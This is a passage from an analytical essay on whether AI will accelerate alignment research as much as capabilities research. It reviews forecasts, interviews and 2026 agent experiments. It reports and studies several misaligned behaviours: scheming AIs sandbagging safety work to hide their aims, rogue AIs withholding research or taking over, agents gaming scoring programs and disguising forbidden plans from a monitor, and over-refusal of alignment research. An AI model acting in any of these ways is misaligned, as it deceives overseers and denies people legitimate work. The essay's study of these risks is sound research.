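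Dai's plan would slow capabilities research, so it does not require safety research to speed up. It does require trust, and he warns that better strategy would help misaligned systems take over. He also distinguishes his plan from proposals that AI systems refuse capabilities research on their own initiative. Companies would treat refusal as a fault and could probably train it away. Dai instead wants AI systems to work with people and persuade more of them.

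One commenter replied that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate the world, and that AI systems would differ from them mainly in having more influence. Another comment raises the worry that training might succeed in making AI systems underestimate the risks of greater capabilities.

### Why scheming would mainly hurt safety research

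A scheming AI has a reason to do safety research badly, because good work could help people discover and remove its hidden aims. It has less reason to do capabilities research badly, because poor work would soon show up in the results and might lead the company to retrain or replace it, while good work would make the company depend on it more.

Commercial pressure doesn't solve this problem. Greenblatt and Stastny point out that a scheming AI that waits for its chance to act looks as good to a company as an honest one, and possibly better, since it may be trying to score well on the company's tests.

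Scheming can hold back safety research even if no AI ever sabotages it, because a company that can't rule out scheming has to limit its AI systems to work it can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks a company should use it only temporarily, if at all, to do enough research to rule out scheming in later systems. He is more optimistic about getting empirical work this way than conceptual work, which safety research probably needs more of.

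Even empirical science has rarely had to withstand deliberate deception. Carlsmith wonders whether a team of Einsteins could have misled other physicists who were watching for deception. He leaves the question open but thinks experiments and mathematics leave much less room for deception than verbal argument does.

If the probability of scheming is the same at every level of capability, the risk of scheming lowers the ratio of safety to capabilities output by a constant amount. If more capable systems are more likely to scheme, as Greenblatt and Stastny believe, the ratio falls as capability grows.

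The first automated researchers might not scheme. In April 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to do most expert work might resemble them if they arrived soon. He also argues that individual AI systems can contribute to alignment research through limited, short-term tasks, without having long-term goals of their own.

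He has heard the opposite view, that any AI able to do serious science as well as top humans would start to ask what it really wants and then turn against people. On that view, AI systems doing capabilities research would also scheme, but safety research would still suffer most, because the systems would have more reason to do it badly.

### A rogue AI's own alignment problem

A rogue AI that wants to build a more capable successor faces a version of the alignment problem, because the successor might not share its aims. Carlsmith observes that rogue AI systems would probably have to solve this problem eventually. He also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do alignment research at the level of top human experts. So someone would probably have had an AI capable of that research for at least some time before a loss of control.

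This is a partial answer to the claim that the abilities needed for safety research will arrive much later than the dangerous ones. But a rogue AI might take over first and work on alignment afterwards. A commenter on *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* considers this plausible if alignment is hard enough that the first systems able to take over can't solve it quickly. Greenblatt and Stastny think it possible but unlikely that AI systems could take over before any of them can do all safety work. Carlsmith notes that people would be no better off if a rogue AI then failed to align its successor.

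An AI building a successor also has an easier problem than its developers, because it only has to pass on its own aims and doesn't have to work out what people want. Another commenter guesses that an AI could improve itself a great deal with reasonable safety for itself. Even if an AI fully solved the problem of passing on its aims, the solution might not help people control the successor.

Until a scheming AI has such a solution, it has a reason to hold back capabilities research too, since a stronger successor with different aims would threaten it as well. The first commenter thinks that if AI systems don't rapidly improve themselves on existing hardware, the most likely reason is that they refuse to do so until they have solved alignment. The commenter expects that in most of those cases, they can refuse only because they have already taken over.

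In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, as another comment recalls, an AI called Agent-4 works out how to align its successor to itself, and until then it holds back research that people could use to replace it. Agent-4 has the ability that safety research needs, but its developers don't get the benefit. Carlsmith's argument therefore supports equal ability much better than it supports equal output, and most of his essay is about cases in which AI systems can do alignment research but people fail to get it from them safely.

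## Forecasts that score research areas one by one

Most of the arguments so far give reasons why AI will help one field more than the other, but not how much each reason counts. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* puts numbers on many of these reasons. Wehner forecasts the order in which AI will speed up different areas of AI research tenfold, so that ten years of progress take one. He expects most areas of capabilities research to get there before safety research.

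He illustrates why the order matters with two imagined futures. In the first, AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up much until 2032 because it needs new ideas and has unclear feedback. In the second, AI helps safety researchers solve key problems in 2030, while capabilities research has to wait for more computing power and speeds up only in 2032. AI can do research in 2030 in both futures, but what holds back each field differs.

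### Ten areas and seven factors

Wehner chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research. He scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed up the work more easily. To set his scores, he skimmed papers and read AI-written reports about the day-to-day work in each area. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also scored the areas. His own judgment makes up five-eighths of each final score, and the three models' ratings make up the rest. An area's overall score is a weighted average of the seven factors.

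| Area | Field | Kind of work | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding | Capabilities | Building software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | Getting the same performance from less computing power | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | Producing and selecting training data | 6.22 |
| Post-training | Capabilities | Improving a model after its first, general training | 6.21 |
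| Dangerous capability evaluations | Safety | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | Finding ways to use AI safely even if it is scheming | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | Working out what happens inside a model | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | Improving the first, general training | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | Safety | Helping people judge work they could not judge alone | 4.76 |
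| Alignment theory | Safety | Working out in theory what alignment requires | 4.04 |

Capabilities research has a higher average score (6.45) than safety research (5.21), but three safety areas score higher than pre-training, which depends heavily on computing power. The highest and lowest safety areas are also further apart (1.89) than the two averages (1.24). AI could therefore transform the testing of dangerous capabilities while barely speeding up alignment theory.

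Wehner expects theory to be slow because it depends on insight and because progress is hard to recognize. David Demitri Africa reports a similar view about theoretical computer science in his research notes. Theorists have to decide which details of a problem to leave out, and it is hard to verify that they have chosen well. In machine learning, researchers can partly make up for a lack of intuition by running many experiments.

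### Which factors produce the gap

The next table shows the average score for each factor. A high score for computing power means the work needs little of it, and a high score for scheming means scheming threatens the work less. Wehner published the individual scores and weights but didn't calculate these averages, the last column or the alternative results below.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to capabilities' lead |
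|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Economic incentive for companies | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Little threat from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
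| All factors | 8.6 | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Feedback and computing power have by far the largest effects, but they nearly cancel out. The remaining lead is about as large as the combined effect of the other five factors.

We can use these numbers for a rough test of the symmetry objection, according to which any gap between the fields has to come from verification or allocation. Feedback quality corresponds roughly to verification. Economic incentive corresponds roughly to allocation, since it measures how much staff time, computing power and money companies would put into automating an area. If the objection is right, the gap should disappear when we average only the other factors.

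| Factors left out | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| Feedback | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| Feedback and economic incentive | 6.11 | 5.74 |
| Feedback, economic incentive and computing power | 4.53 | 6.78 |

If feedback is left out of the scoring, safety and capabilities research score almost the same, and if economic incentive is left out too, safety scores higher. So although the forecast favors capabilities research, its explanation of the gap matches the objection's.

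But it doesn't support the objection's second premise, that a gain in ability raises output in both fields by the same factor, because the remaining scores are far from equal. Safety research needs more insight and is more vulnerable to scheming, but it needs less computing power, and in Wehner's numbers this advantage outweighs the disadvantages. If we leave out computing power too, capabilities research leads by more than two points, almost all of which come from insight and scheming.

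The result therefore depends on whether safety research needs so little computing power. Safety's lead in the third row disappears if its average score for computing power is 7.2 instead of 8.1. The score could easily fall that far if more safety experiments have to use the most capable models.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes such a change in one project. The author's team had been testing small variations of an algorithm on toy models, in batches that took less than an hour and gave fairly clear results. When they switched to real models, the jobs took more than three hours, computing power became more of an obstacle, and the results became harder to judge. The author then expected another six to 12 months of better tools to make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

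The test also favors the objection by leaving out all of Wehner's feedback score. That score covers training models as well as checking results, and a lack of feedback for training counts against premise 2. If half the weight on feedback reflects training, and we leave out only the other half along with economic incentive, capabilities research is still ahead by 6.06 to 5.62.

### Objections to the scores

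Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly. The scores and weights are both opinions. The three AI models aren't much of an independent check, since they learned from many of the same papers and discussions that people in the field read.

The result depends heavily on some of the weights. Economic incentive counts for only a fifth as much as feedback, although companies decide what to train their models for. If the two factors had equal weight, capabilities' lead would grow from 1.24 to 1.98. For the fields to score equally, the weight on computing power would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4.

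Wehner lists several things he left out:

- how far people can divide the work and do it in parallel
- steps that still have to wait for a human
- the effects of partial automation
- researchers moving from one area to another
- problems that get harder as researchers solve the easy ones or as adversaries get stronger

A weighted average can also mislead because a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another. Alignment theory scores 10 for computing power and 1.38 for feedback, but a theorist who can't tell whether a theory is right gains little from not needing chips. If the slowest step limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law, the average makes theory look easier to speed up than it is. The same is true of pre-training, which scores 2.12 for computing power and 7.50 for feedback.

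The forecast also can't show whether the slower areas are only delayed or fall further and further behind, because it covers only the order in which areas reach a single threshold. Wehner writes that the tenfold threshold is arbitrary and that cumulative progress is what matters. He thinks his conclusions would be roughly the same for any speed-up from twofold to thirtyfold.

One reader objected that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs little taste or creativity. The five capabilities areas all concern improvements to today's language models, and none covers work like OpenAI's early experiments with making models much larger or the invention of the transformer, the design on which those models are built. Wehner agreed that he had mostly been thinking of current methods, and that his forecast becomes much less relevant if another approach leads to AGI. Giving both fields the same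 score for insight would reduce capabilities' lead to 0.86.

Another commenter pointed out that the first AI systems able to do such research may not be scheming, and suggested treating the scheming and non-scheming cases separately. Wehner replied that he had already halved the weight on scheming because he was unsure about it. Capabilities research is ahead by 6.34 to 5.40 even without the scheming factor, so the forecast does not depend on it.

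The same commenter argued that feedback on capabilities research will get worse as AI improves. Suppose a model can do most tasks that take a person a week. To find out whether a new training method has made it better, researchers have to give it even longer tasks and wait, or find a quicker measure. Pre-training already has one, which is how well the model predicts text. Efficiency research doesn't need one, because its aim is to keep ability the same at a lower cost. The problem would grow in the other three capabilities areas.

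The most direct safety test is too dangerous to run, so safety researchers have always had to use substitutes, many of which the commenter thinks are short. If feedback in the three affected capabilities areas got as bad as the safety average, capabilities' lead would fall by half, to 0.62. But short tests help safety research only if they are informative, and they are less informative when models recognize them as tests.

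A third commenter suggested adding a factor for work in which quantity matters more than quality. A large number of mediocre ideas for pre-training is probably useless, but research on AI control can use many examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in code, even if the flaws would fool only amateurs. Wehner agreed that this favors AI control, and added that it also favors data generation and the testing of dangerous capabilities, but he didn't think it changed his conclusion.

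### What interviews and surveys ask

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is an interview study in which 20 of 25 researchers warned about automated AI research. Field and his colleagues invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were in academia.

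None of the 14 planned questions was about whether AI would speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. The closest concern participants raised, in 17 of the interviews, was what Field and colleagues call "adaptation lag", the fear that AI would develop faster than regulation, institutions and human understanding could follow. Three participants also mentioned the pressure on companies to use automated researchers quickly for commercial advantage.

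Adaptation lag compares AI with people, while the symmetry objection compares two kinds of research done by the same AI. Someone can expect governments to fall far behind and still think AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research. In the growth model, human institutions are like safety researchers who work without AI help, and the plain compounding argument holds for such researchers.

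Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. If safety research depends more on ideas, as Wehner assumed in the scores, this is a reason to expect AI to speed it up less. But the participants were talking about AI research in general.

The study doesn't estimate how common any of these views are. Its sample wasn't random, since it recruited ten participants through personal contacts or recommendations and seven because they had published on relevant subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Field alone devised the categories for sorting their answers.

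In Field (2026), *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay about the interviews, he reports that nearly everyone expected AI to improve faster than people can evaluate, measure and govern it. Sixteen of the 25 nevertheless expressed doubt at some point that the improvements would feed on themselves. Field draws his own conclusion that AI will get better at AI research faster than at other kinds of work, for three reasons:

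- People can check automatically whether code works.
- The leading companies are trying to automate AI research.
- Better AI helps to build better AI.

The first two reasons are about verification and allocation, so a defender of the symmetry objection can accept both. The third is compounding. Field contrasts AI research with fields such as music and literature, where success is largely subjective. Safety research is much closer to capabilities research than those fields are, and much of it is programming. His reasons suggest that AI will help with the programming early, but they give little indication of how soon it will help with conceptual work.

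A brief search found no survey that asks experts about safety and capabilities research separately. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median estimate for speed was three times. METR reported no separate figures for safety and capabilities researchers.

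METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew of METR's earlier experiment, in which people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. Their work may also differ from that of the other groups. A gap between the answers of safety and capabilities researchers could likewise come from the work itself or from how skeptical each group is.

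Such a survey would also have to separate speed from value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken much longer, though the dashboard matters little to the project. If AI mostly speeds up the less important parts of safety research, safety researchers could report the same speedup as capabilities researchers but a much smaller gain in value.

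The forecasts Wehner found also don't distinguish between research areas. In one, by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would accelerate threefold by 2029, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8%.

He suggests improving his numbers by asking researchers to break their work into tasks, and by running repeated experiments on how much AI speeds up people in different areas. He learned from one pilot interview to ask how much faster a particular tool would make someone, rather than ask for ratings on an abstract scale from 1 to 10, the kind of scale his forecast uses.

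## Experiments with AI agents doing safety and capabilities research

In 2026, researchers gave AI agents real research tasks and compared the results with human work. The agents did well in both safety and capabilities research when a computer could score the results, but they did badly on open-ended questions that only experts could judge.

### Safety problems with a score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a strong one and gets some of them wrong. The researcher has to find a training method that makes the strong model better than the weak one.

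In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how they gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The student model was about eight times the size of its teacher, though both were small. Its main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

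The ceiling is how well the same student does after training on correct labels. The score is 0.75 if the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. One of their simpler methods trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher labels most confidently, then on all of them. It scored 0.68. (Lermen cites this study as a report of thousands of agents working in parallel, but thousands is only what its authors consider possible in principle.)

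In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults of AI models. The faults included flattering users, making false statements under pressure, revealing private information and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train a small model. The agents could not copy the behavior of a more capable model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

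A separate program tested each method on three to five safety benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed. A method had to improve every benchmark to get a combined score above zero. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents improved the combined score for all ten faults.

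### The human competition

Neither study shows that agents are better than the best human researchers. Wen and colleagues' human baseline came from tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited answers to the scoring program and keep whatever happened to score well on the final test, which may account for some of the difference between 0.97 and 0.23.

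Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best agent method for each of the seven beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities.

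But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

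The low cost of each attempt is itself an advantage of automated research. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A person given 150 attempts might have done as well as the agents, but few projects could pay for that.

The two studies differ on how much direction agents need. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents progressed faster and got a better final result when each started from a different research direction. Otherwise, they soon concentrated on a few similar ideas. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. Their agents used a newer model and began with a survey of the literature, either of which may explain the difference.

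The agents in the later study still had a narrow range of ideas. To reduce flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the agents produced ideas that the judge rated as more novel than the human ones. In a later audit, the novel method worked much better against power-seeking but worse against flattery.

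### Results in new settings

A method that scores well on a safety benchmark is of little use if it works only on that benchmark. Wen and colleagues took two methods their agents had found for chatbot answers and tried them on mathematics and coding. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

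Wen and colleagues then tried another successful method, which had scored 0.78, in Anthropic's production training system with Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they failed to get a clear enough signal from the model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. They also observe that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models where the agents found them.

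Chen and colleagues got better results. They hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents, and the top method improved the model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods they selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In tests with Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke misbehavior, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods tuned to a single benchmark did not generalize.

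In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The agent's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

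This is a small version of the plan in which each AI system helps to align its successor. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The agent also optimized for the same kind of audit that measured its success. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would need to know before relying on them.

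Anthropic presents this work as a way to help safety research keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The experiments support that claim for faults that people have already identified and can measure. If a new fault appears only in more capable models, agents will have no benchmark to work with until someone recognizes the fault and builds one.

### How the agents cheated

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace, but the agents still recovered some of them. An agent would change one uncertain answer, submit the whole set again and see whether the score rose. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, so they did not need the teacher or the student. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct.

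Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some shortcuts worked on test data chosen to be different from the training data, because the same patterns occurred in both. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new data sets.

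Chen and colleagues used more safeguards, including an AI monitor that read the code for every method before it ran. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted a method unchanged, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

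These safeguards are possible because someone can define success in advance and hide part of the test, but a conceptual argument about a future system may have no test to hide.

### One capabilities task across several models

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

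Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was and does not mean real training became 52 times as fast. It considers it more informative to compare the models with each other and with a human on the same task.

Those comparisons still depend on the choice of scale. Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. Measured by the share of running time removed, the same results are about 67% and 98%, which looks like a much smaller improvement. The scores in both safety experiments cannot exceed 1, so no method could score seventeen times as high as one that already scores 0.23.

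Even so, this is the only one of these experiments in which successive models were given the same task. It shows that models quickly got better at one kind of capabilities research. There is no equivalent series for a safety task, so we can't tell whether they improved at the same rate there.

### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that no program could score. They gave each of the central questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers because the original papers were not yet public.

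One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The researchers considered this important for safety because a model's personality can affect whether it cheats or takes unauthorized actions. The other was how to build a detector that warns users when a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data have changed. This is a reliability problem, and solving it would not make the model more capable.

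Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in an endless series of errors.

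On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both rejection scores. The reviewers liked the agents' literature searches and thought their initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours.

The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then used its remaining 110 hours to argue that the model's internal workings offered no advantage for detecting the problem. One of the original authors objected that a few failed attempts can't show that every other attempt would fail.

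AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers, and the lack of a score would be less of an obstacle in both safety and capabilities research. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

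The team repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own agent software to find out whether the software around the model had caused the earlier failures. This agent found a more realistic data set but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its whole model budget in just over two days, most of it before testing any solution on a large scale.

Two questions are too few to establish how good agents are at open-ended research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The companies have since released more capable models.

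Anthropic has some evidence that its models' research judgment is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during an investigation, and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the investigation's outcome, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 others, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

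The papers in the shadow evaluation failed in a way that experts could easily see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* is mainly about a worse outcome, in which alignment research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so developers wrongly believe that the next system is aligned. Agents that write better papers without developing better judgment could make this outcome more likely.

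### What the results mean for the symmetry objection

The scored experiments are evidence against the view that AI agents will be useful for capabilities research long before they can help with safety. The two kinds of research seem to require many of the same skills, since all the scored tasks required agents to propose changes, write code and learn from the results. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, linked the two in his newsletter Import AI (2026), describing Wen and colleagues' safety experiment as a tentative sign that AI research can be automated.

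The open-ended experiment suggests that the lack of a clear score is a problem outside safety research too. The agent did at least as badly on the detector question, which is a general machine learning problem, as on the personality question. This fits the symmetry objection's claim that gaps between safety and capabilities research come from how hard the results are to verify. But none of the questions was about making AI more capable, so the experiment can't show how agents would do on open-ended capabilities research.

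The table shows why the results don't allow a direct comparison of the two fields.

| Experiment | Agents | Highest possible score | Human comparison | Results in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision (Wen and colleagues) | Nine, on Opus 4.6 | 1 | Two authors tuning existing methods for seven days | Mixed on small models, no clear gain on a production model |
| Ten known faults (Chen and colleagues) | Five per fault, on Opus 4.8 | 1 | 28 researchers who could not revise their ideas | Gains on hidden benchmarks and larger models |
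| Faster training code (Anthropic) | Successive Claude models | No fixed maximum | A skilled researcher, fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours | Not a measure of real training speed |
| Open-ended questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | One lead agent per question, on Opus 4.8 | 6 | The standard of a leading conference | Similar failure with GPT-5.6 Sol on one question |

The choice of safety tasks matters even more than these differences. Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a measurable outcome, which they say most alignment research lacks. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks. The two studies therefore show what agents can do on the safety research that is easiest to check, but not how much safety research is that easy to check.

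David Demitri Africa, who later reviewed the personality paper, had predicted this pattern in March. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected much less help with formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. He predicted that AI would make researchers about twice as productive at formalization, with no major change for 18 months.

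Africa thinks formalization is the bottleneck in most of his team's research. For example, someone has to define deception precisely enough to write a test for it, then decide whether the test captures what people are worried about. In the scored experiments, people had done this work before the agents started. He describes the quantitative evidence on AI's ability to formalize as thin.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training to test. But more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for several days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. An agent could run 144 half-hour tests in the time it takes to run one three-day test. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which experiments will succeed, so that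 agents run only the most promising ones.

### A test with matched tasks

A brief search found no study that compares the same agents on similar safety and capabilities tasks and repeats the comparison with several generations of models. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 earlier evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing AI research, but describe none of them as making this comparison.

Chen and colleagues' experiment could supply one half of such a test. It rewards agents for making a small model safer and rejects methods that damage its other abilities. The other half would reward agents for making the same model better at mathematics or at following instructions, and reject methods that make it less safe. Both halves would use the same agents, training time and computing power. PostTrainBench, an existing benchmark in which agents train small models to answer questions better, comes close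 to the second half.

For open-ended work, researchers could use shadow evaluations. These would require unpublished papers from both safety and capabilities research, matched by how much time and computing power the original projects took.

To avoid the problem of units, the test should measure how long agents take to reach a fixed standard, such as the result that skilled people achieve in 40 hours. An agent that reaches it in four hours has a speed-up of ten. In the growth model, the safety speed-up rises with ability C to the power a, and the capabilities speed-up rises with C to the power b. Taking logarithms and eliminating C gives:

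log(safety speed-up) = (a/b) × log(capabilities speed-up) + constant

Researchers could plot one point for each generation of models and measure the slope, which is a/b. A slope of 1 would support premise 2 of the symmetry objection, and a slope below 1 would mean that safety falls further behind as models improve. The test has to include several generations, because one isn't enough to tell a constant delay from a widening gap.

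The researchers would also have to separate the quality of the work from people's ability to judge it. They could have two groups grade each result, one with access to hidden tests or unpublished findings from the original research, and the other with only what an ordinary reviewer has. The first group's grades would show whether agents do equally good work in safety and capabilities research. Comparing the two groups' grades would show how often ordinary reviewers accept work that is wrong, and whether they do so more often in safety research.

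Company policies could distort the results of these experiments. Africa reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude refuses alignment research too readily. Kirgis and colleagues did not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Researchers would have to record refusals and deliberate limits separately, because both reflect a company's decisions more than a model's ability.

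A thorough test, with 20 open-ended questions from each field, four generations of models and $3,000 per run, would cost $480,000 in model use alone, and experts would have to grade 160 papers. Anthropic could start with a much cheaper test, because it already runs its training-code task on every new model, and Wen and colleagues have published the code for their safety task. Running both tasks at each release and recording how long each model takes to reach a fixed score would give a first estimate of the slope for that pair of tasks.

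The choice of tasks could still hide a gap between the fields. Suppose that AI makes scored work ten times as fast and open-ended work twice as fast, in safety and capabilities research alike. Matched pairs of tasks would then show equal speedups in both fields. But if scored work takes up 80% of the time in a capabilities project and only 40% in a safety project, the capabilities project becomes 5.6 times as fast and the safety project 2.9 times. To detect this, researchers would also need to measure how long each kind of work takes in a random sample of real projects from each field.

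## How AI companies divide labor and compute between the two

The symmetry objection holds only while the division of labor between capabilities and safety research stays fixed, so it matters how AI companies split their researchers and chips between the two and what might change that split. One company made a public promise about the split years before it had automated researchers.

### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

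In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured as of that month. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on large amounts of computing power.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting the promised 20%.

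OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 to safety. Even if it had kept the pledge, safety's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. If the total had grown tenfold, the same chips would have been 2% of it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in September 2026

From July 13 to 20, 2026, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

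News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Mint and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* give it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-run research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as AI-run research's share of all research computing power, which would not measure safety work. If the first reading is right, safety gets about twice as large a share of computing power in Anthropic's AI-run research as in its research overall, which would be mild evidence against the fear that automation pulls resources toward capabilities.

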